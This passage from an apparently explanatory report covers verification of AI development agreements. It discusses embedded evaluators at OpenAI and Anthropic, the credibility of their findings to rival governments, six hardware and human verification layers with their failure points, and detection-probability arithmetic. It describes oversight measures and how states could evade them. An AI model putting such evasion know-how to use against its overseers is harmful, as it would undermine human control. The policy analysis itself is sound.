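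A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR's task comes closest to inspecting a training run. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR will use saved copies of the model and training records to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far.

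The terms differ considerably. The terms in the table come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Mowshowitz.

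| Evaluator | Access | Main restrictions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto on findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | No internal Slack messages; substantive talks only with approved staff unless OpenAI is informed | OpenAI can ask for redactions; what staff say needs its confirmation or independent proof |
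| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a few models and selected safety tests | OpenAI approves the team and any further access | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

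### Whether a foreign government would believe them

METR's first major result from inside a laboratory shows what such a report can offer a rival. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. The work began before Amodei's promise and was separate from it. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

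This resembles the information barrier in a warhead inspection, except that people, rather than a device, examine the secrets and give everyone else a short answer. The method is useful only to those who trust the evaluators, and in this case the answer was vague. METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or three times. If an agreement had limited progress to 1.5 times the old rate, even a friendly evaluator could not have established whether Anthropic was complying.

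Beijing would have good reason to believe METR when it criticizes an American AI company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold in July. METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to have published either finding. But a report that an American company was restraining its AI development would suit Washington, so Beijing would ask whether the U.S. government had arranged it.

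The signalling example shows how much such doubts matter. Suppose an honest evaluator detects 70 per cent of violations and raises no false alarms, but a racing government might force it to stay silent. The effective detection probability is then

0.7 × chance that the evaluator can speak freely

That chance must be at least 76 per cent to reach the required 53 per cent, so a Chinese official who thought there was a one-in-four chance that Washington could silence METR would not have enough evidence to hold back.

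Washington would find it even harder to rely on a Chinese evaluator. Asia Society finds that China has no frontier-AI evaluator with clear authority, because ministries, security services, the armed forces and new technical networks share the work. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release in the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI, reported in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

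Some features of the American programmes could still help in an agreement between states. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators confirm or refute specific claims by the developer. Those claims are currently about whether models are safe, but a developer could also claim that it had trained nothing above an agreed size. METR has the right to report where redactions affected its findings, so a foreign reader would know about gaps. A foreign observer could also choose at random which records the domestic evaluator checks, without seeing them.

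### Six layers of verification

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They describe six layers, three based on hardware and three on people, and argue that each could eventually verify compliance on its own. The table shows their assessment of each layer alongside its most obvious point of failure.

| Layer | Main advantage | What could defeat it |
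|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most detailed view of what a chip did | A flaw or back door in the chip |
| Network taps | Some versions work with existing chips | A compromised facility for analysing the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Work with existing chips | The same compromised facility, or large measurement errors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Need little preparation | A small and loyal team |
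| Interviews | Need little preparation | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | May need no consent | Effective counter-intelligence |

The six layers do not include foreign inspectors with free access to a company's files, because Baker and colleagues want to keep models, data and code confidential. They expect that a determined state could evade the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. For now, a government that wanted several layers would have to rely mainly on people.

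### What a second method adds

Two methods are independent if one is no more likely to miss a violation when the other has missed it. Suppose each detects 32 per cent of violations. Both miss a violation with a probability of 0.68 × 0.68, so together they detect

1 − 0.68² ≈ 0.54

Two independent methods that each catch 32 per cent of violations would together catch about 54 per cent, just above the 53 per cent needed in the signalling example. If both always fail in the same cases, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 32 per cent. To reach the threshold, the second method must catch at least 31 per cent of the violations that the first one misses, and it would catch only 32 per cent of them even if the two were completely independent.

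Adding methods also increases the number of false alarms. The figures in the next table apply if both states use the same independent methods and treat any alarm as a violation. The last column adds a follow-up inquiry that clears nine out of ten false alarms and never excuses a real violation.

| Methods, each detecting 32% | Combined detection | Needed without false alarms | Needed if each gives 5% false alarms | Needed with follow-up |
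|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 53% | 69% | 55% |
| 2 | 54% | 53% | 83% | 57% |
| 3 | 69% | 53% | 94% | 58% |
| 4 | 79% | 53% | Impossible | 60% |

A procedure for explaining alarms may be more useful than another sensor, because three weak methods are sufficient when alarms are followed up. Without follow-up, each extra method raises the required detection probability until no probability is high enough.

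Several of the six layers could fail together. Taps and power sensors may both send their data to the same trusted facility, so corrupting that facility would defeat both. If the facility uses the same type of chip as the data centre, a back door in the chip could defeat all three hardware layers. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all depend on someone who knows about the violation and will talk, so a security service that chooses the staff carefully weakens all three. Whole-lab inspectors and embedded evaluators both read the company's own logs, so false logs would mislead both.

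A cheating state can also choose where to cheat. Suppose a tap and a team of inspectors each detect 32 per cent of violations in declared data centres, and intelligence agencies detect 32 per cent of those in hidden ones. The state would face a 54 per cent chance of detection at a declared site but only 32 per cent at a hidden one, so it would build a hidden site. Adding a third method at declared sites would not change that choice. The verifier would do better to add a second way of finding hidden sites, such as a count of chips from the factories, provided the count did not depend on the same informants as the intelligence agencies.
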